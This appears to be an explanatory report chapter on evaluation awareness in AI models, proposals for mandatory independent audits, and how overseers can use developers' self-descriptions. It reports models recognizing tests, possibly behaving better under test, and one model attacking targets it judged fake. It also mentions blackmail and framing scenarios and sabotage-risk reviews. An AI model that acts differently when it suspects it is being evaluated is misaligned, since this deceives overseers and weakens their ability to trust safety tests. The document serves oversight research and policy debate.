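An AI model may pass a test because it detects that it is being tested. Researchers call this ability *evaluation awareness*, and by 2025 it was affecting published results. *Apollo's GPT-5 evaluations (for OpenAI's system card)* describes deception tests run by Apollo Research, an outside evaluator. In 48% of samples, GPT-5 reasoned about how its work would be graded, and in 14% it showed awareness that the test concerned its alignment.

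In 2025, Anthropic decided not to report full results for Claude Haiku 4.5 on scenarios meant to provoke blackmail, attempted murder and framing somebody for a crime. The model had shown many clear signs of recognizing all three scenarios, according to a passage that Willison (2025) quotes. Apollo tested Claude Sonnet 4.5 and couldn't rule out that its low deception rates were "at least partially driven by its evaluation awareness," according to Fortune's *‘I think you’re testing me’* (2025).

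At the second-highest reported setting for reasoning effort, Astra expressed awareness of being tested in 41.1% of Apollo's samples, compared with 27.7% for GPT-5.5 at the same setting. At maximum effort, Astra's rate was 50.6%. Apollo had only three days for its tests, and it concluded that the low rates of misbehavior were not substantial evidence about Astra's alignment in either direction. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (Heidari, Memarian and Rabusseau, 2026) describes another case, in which an outside evaluator declined to issue any assessment of a leading model for the same reason.

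Those percentages cover only what the models wrote. Heidari and colleagues found that, in each of six open models, internal activity imperfectly distinguished test prompts from ordinary conversation. Yet at least 93.9% of every model's replies to test prompts gave no sign that it recognized a test. A reply that doesn't mention a test is therefore poor evidence that the model hasn't recognized one.

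In *EvalDetectBench*, Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues (2026) gave 12 models 746 transcripts, some from tests and some from real use, and asked them directly which was which. Shown one of each, the weakest models would rate the test as more test-like 76% of the time and the strongest 89%, compared with 50% for guessing. The newest model from each of the three closed developers did better than its predecessors.

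This is probably an upper limit on what models notice unprompted, since a test is easier to spot when somebody asks whether it is one. The format may also have given some tests away. About three-quarters of the test transcripts were chats rather than agents' work, compared with 56% of the real ones, and the test transcripts leaned toward short questions and answers.

It's less clear how much recognizing a test changes what a model does. GPT-5 appeared to behave better when it voiced awareness of an alignment test, but Apollo traced the overall pattern to differences between the test environments. In OpenAI's simulation, Astra received fewer serious flags than GPT-5.6 Sol (34 versus 73), and a similar advantage remained after OpenAI excluded every task where either model's reasoning mentioned a test. Awareness can also make a model look worse, because a model that thinks the targets are fake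 may attack them when it would have left real ones alone. UK AISI doesn't yet know how far this explains Astra's attacks. An overseer should therefore treat a model's recognition of a test as closer to a flaw in how the test was run than to a failure by the model.

More realistic tests should help. When OpenAI had another model try to pick out the real continuation of each task, that model chose Astra's simulated one 42.6% of the time, close to the 50% expected from guessing. But Astra's reasoning still showed awareness of a test in 9.6% of the simulated tasks, compared with 0.76% for the mix of models that had done the original work. Apollo Research's *The Need for Deeper, White-Box Access* (2026) argues for letting outside testers examine a model's internals as well as its answers. That would give them evidence a model can't change just by behaving well, although in the study of six open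 models the internal signal barely predicted which replies would mention a test.

### Should independent testing be mandatory?

If developers' assurances are weak and readers can't check them, one answer is to have someone else check them. Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026) argue in *Frontier AI Auditing* that publishing more documents won't be enough, because many of the details that matter are legitimately secret and take expertise to interpret. They want outside auditors to see model internals, training processes and governance records, and to interview staff, so that companies are no longer "grading their own homework." Among other steps, they recommend making audits part of government purchasing. Several of them work for organizations that evaluate AI models and could gain business from such rules, though that doesn't make the argument wrong.

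Lawmakers have proposed different versions:

- **Illinois.** Under the law that Governor JB Pritzker signed, auditors confirm that a company complies with its own standards, as NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights' *Show Your Work* (2026) explains.
- **Congress.** Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, introduced a bill to require independent audits and transparency reports, according to the Washington Examiner's *Bipartisan AI oversight bill introduced in House*.
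- **Massachusetts.** A provision sponsored by State Senator Finegold would have independent evaluators test the most capable models themselves for catastrophic risk. Mendelsohn (2026), in *Massachusetts might become the first US state to require independent AI evals*, reports that the Senate passed it in July, but that the House version of the bill has no such provision and the two chambers have until January 5, 2027 to agree.

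The Massachusetts provision comes closest to supplying the evidence of behavior that self-descriptions lack, because it provides for testing the model, whereas an auditor who checks only a company's procedures may never observe it. Compulsory testing also covers developers who would never volunteer, and the prospect of a test gives honest developers a reason to check their own claims first.

The main objection to outside testing is that the tests may not be any good. The Center for Democracy and Technology's *Proposals for Third-Party AI Assessment in 2026* (2026) accepts that outsiders can reduce conflicts of interest, but calls it notoriously difficult to build evaluations that reliably measure what assessors want to measure. Testers also need time and staff. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) comments on a plan for mandatory testing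 by CAISI before release. CAISI could not block a model under this plan, and the developer could go ahead if the agency missed its deadline. The rule would therefore bind developers only to the extent that CAISI could complete its tests on time.

Brundage and colleagues themselves warn that auditing could turn into a box-ticking exercise, and that an accurate finding may become misleading within days or weeks as a system changes. They define four levels of assurance. Auditors could rule out significant deception by the company only at the highest level, and neither of the top two levels is feasible yet.

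Outside audits have drawbacks besides the auditors' fees. Each outsider with access to a model's internals adds another way for somebody to steal them. Tests also hold up good products. In the invented example, a compulsory test would stop 180 of the 200 unsafe components and 40 of the 800 safe ones. If half the unsafe components misbehaved only outside the test, it would stop just 95 of them and the same 40 safe ones.

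That trade is easy to accept for a small number of models whose failure could kill people, even if the test is mediocre, as long as nobody treats a pass as proof. It looks much worse for tens of thousands of agent skills, most of them written by people who could never afford an audit. Automatic scans and limits enforced by the agent's own software would protect users of those skills at far lower cost.

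### Four uses for a self-description

Overseers can use a self-description to decide what to test, even if it turns out to be false. When an app's label reads "Data Not Collected", a tester should look closely at any personal data leaving the phone. METR (2026), another outside evaluator, reviewed a report in which Anthropic assessed the risk of sabotage by Claude Opus 4.6, and listed the company's claims. Anthropic claims first that it found no evidence of dangerous misaligned goals, and then that the model is very unlikely to be able to hide such goals from the assessment. A reviewer should start with the second claim, because if it is false, finding no evidence of such goals means very little.

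A self-description can serve as a commitment. If a developer writes that a trading tool always asks before placing an order, customers have grounds to complain if it doesn't. This works only if the wording is precise and somebody will answer for a breach. An AI model's statement that it would refuse a request does not meet the second condition unless the company that sells the model adopts the promise as its own.

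An admission in a self-description can be a reason to investigate. In the 2026 system card for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1, Anthropic changed its assessment of the risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment from "very low" to "low", citing greater uncertainty after incidents in cybersecurity evaluations. Those incidents are worth investigating whether or not "low" is the right word. A card with no admissions, however, does not show that a system is safe. Overseers should also avoid punishing a developer that admits a problem more heavily than a competitor that never looked for one, or they will soon get fewer admissions.

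Approving a component on its self-description alone is reasonable only where mistakes do little harm and can be reversed. A tool that reformats a copy of a document and has no network access can do little harm if its description is wrong, and the user still has the original. A tool that places orders or emails customers needs a test or an enforced limit before approval. Overseers can often make a riskier component safe enough to approve on its description by running it on copies or cutting off its network access, which may be quicker than checking the description. But a mistake is reversible only if somebody notices it in time. If a tool silently drops one row in every thousand from a spreadsheet, the damage is easy to repair on the first day but may be impossible to repair a year later.
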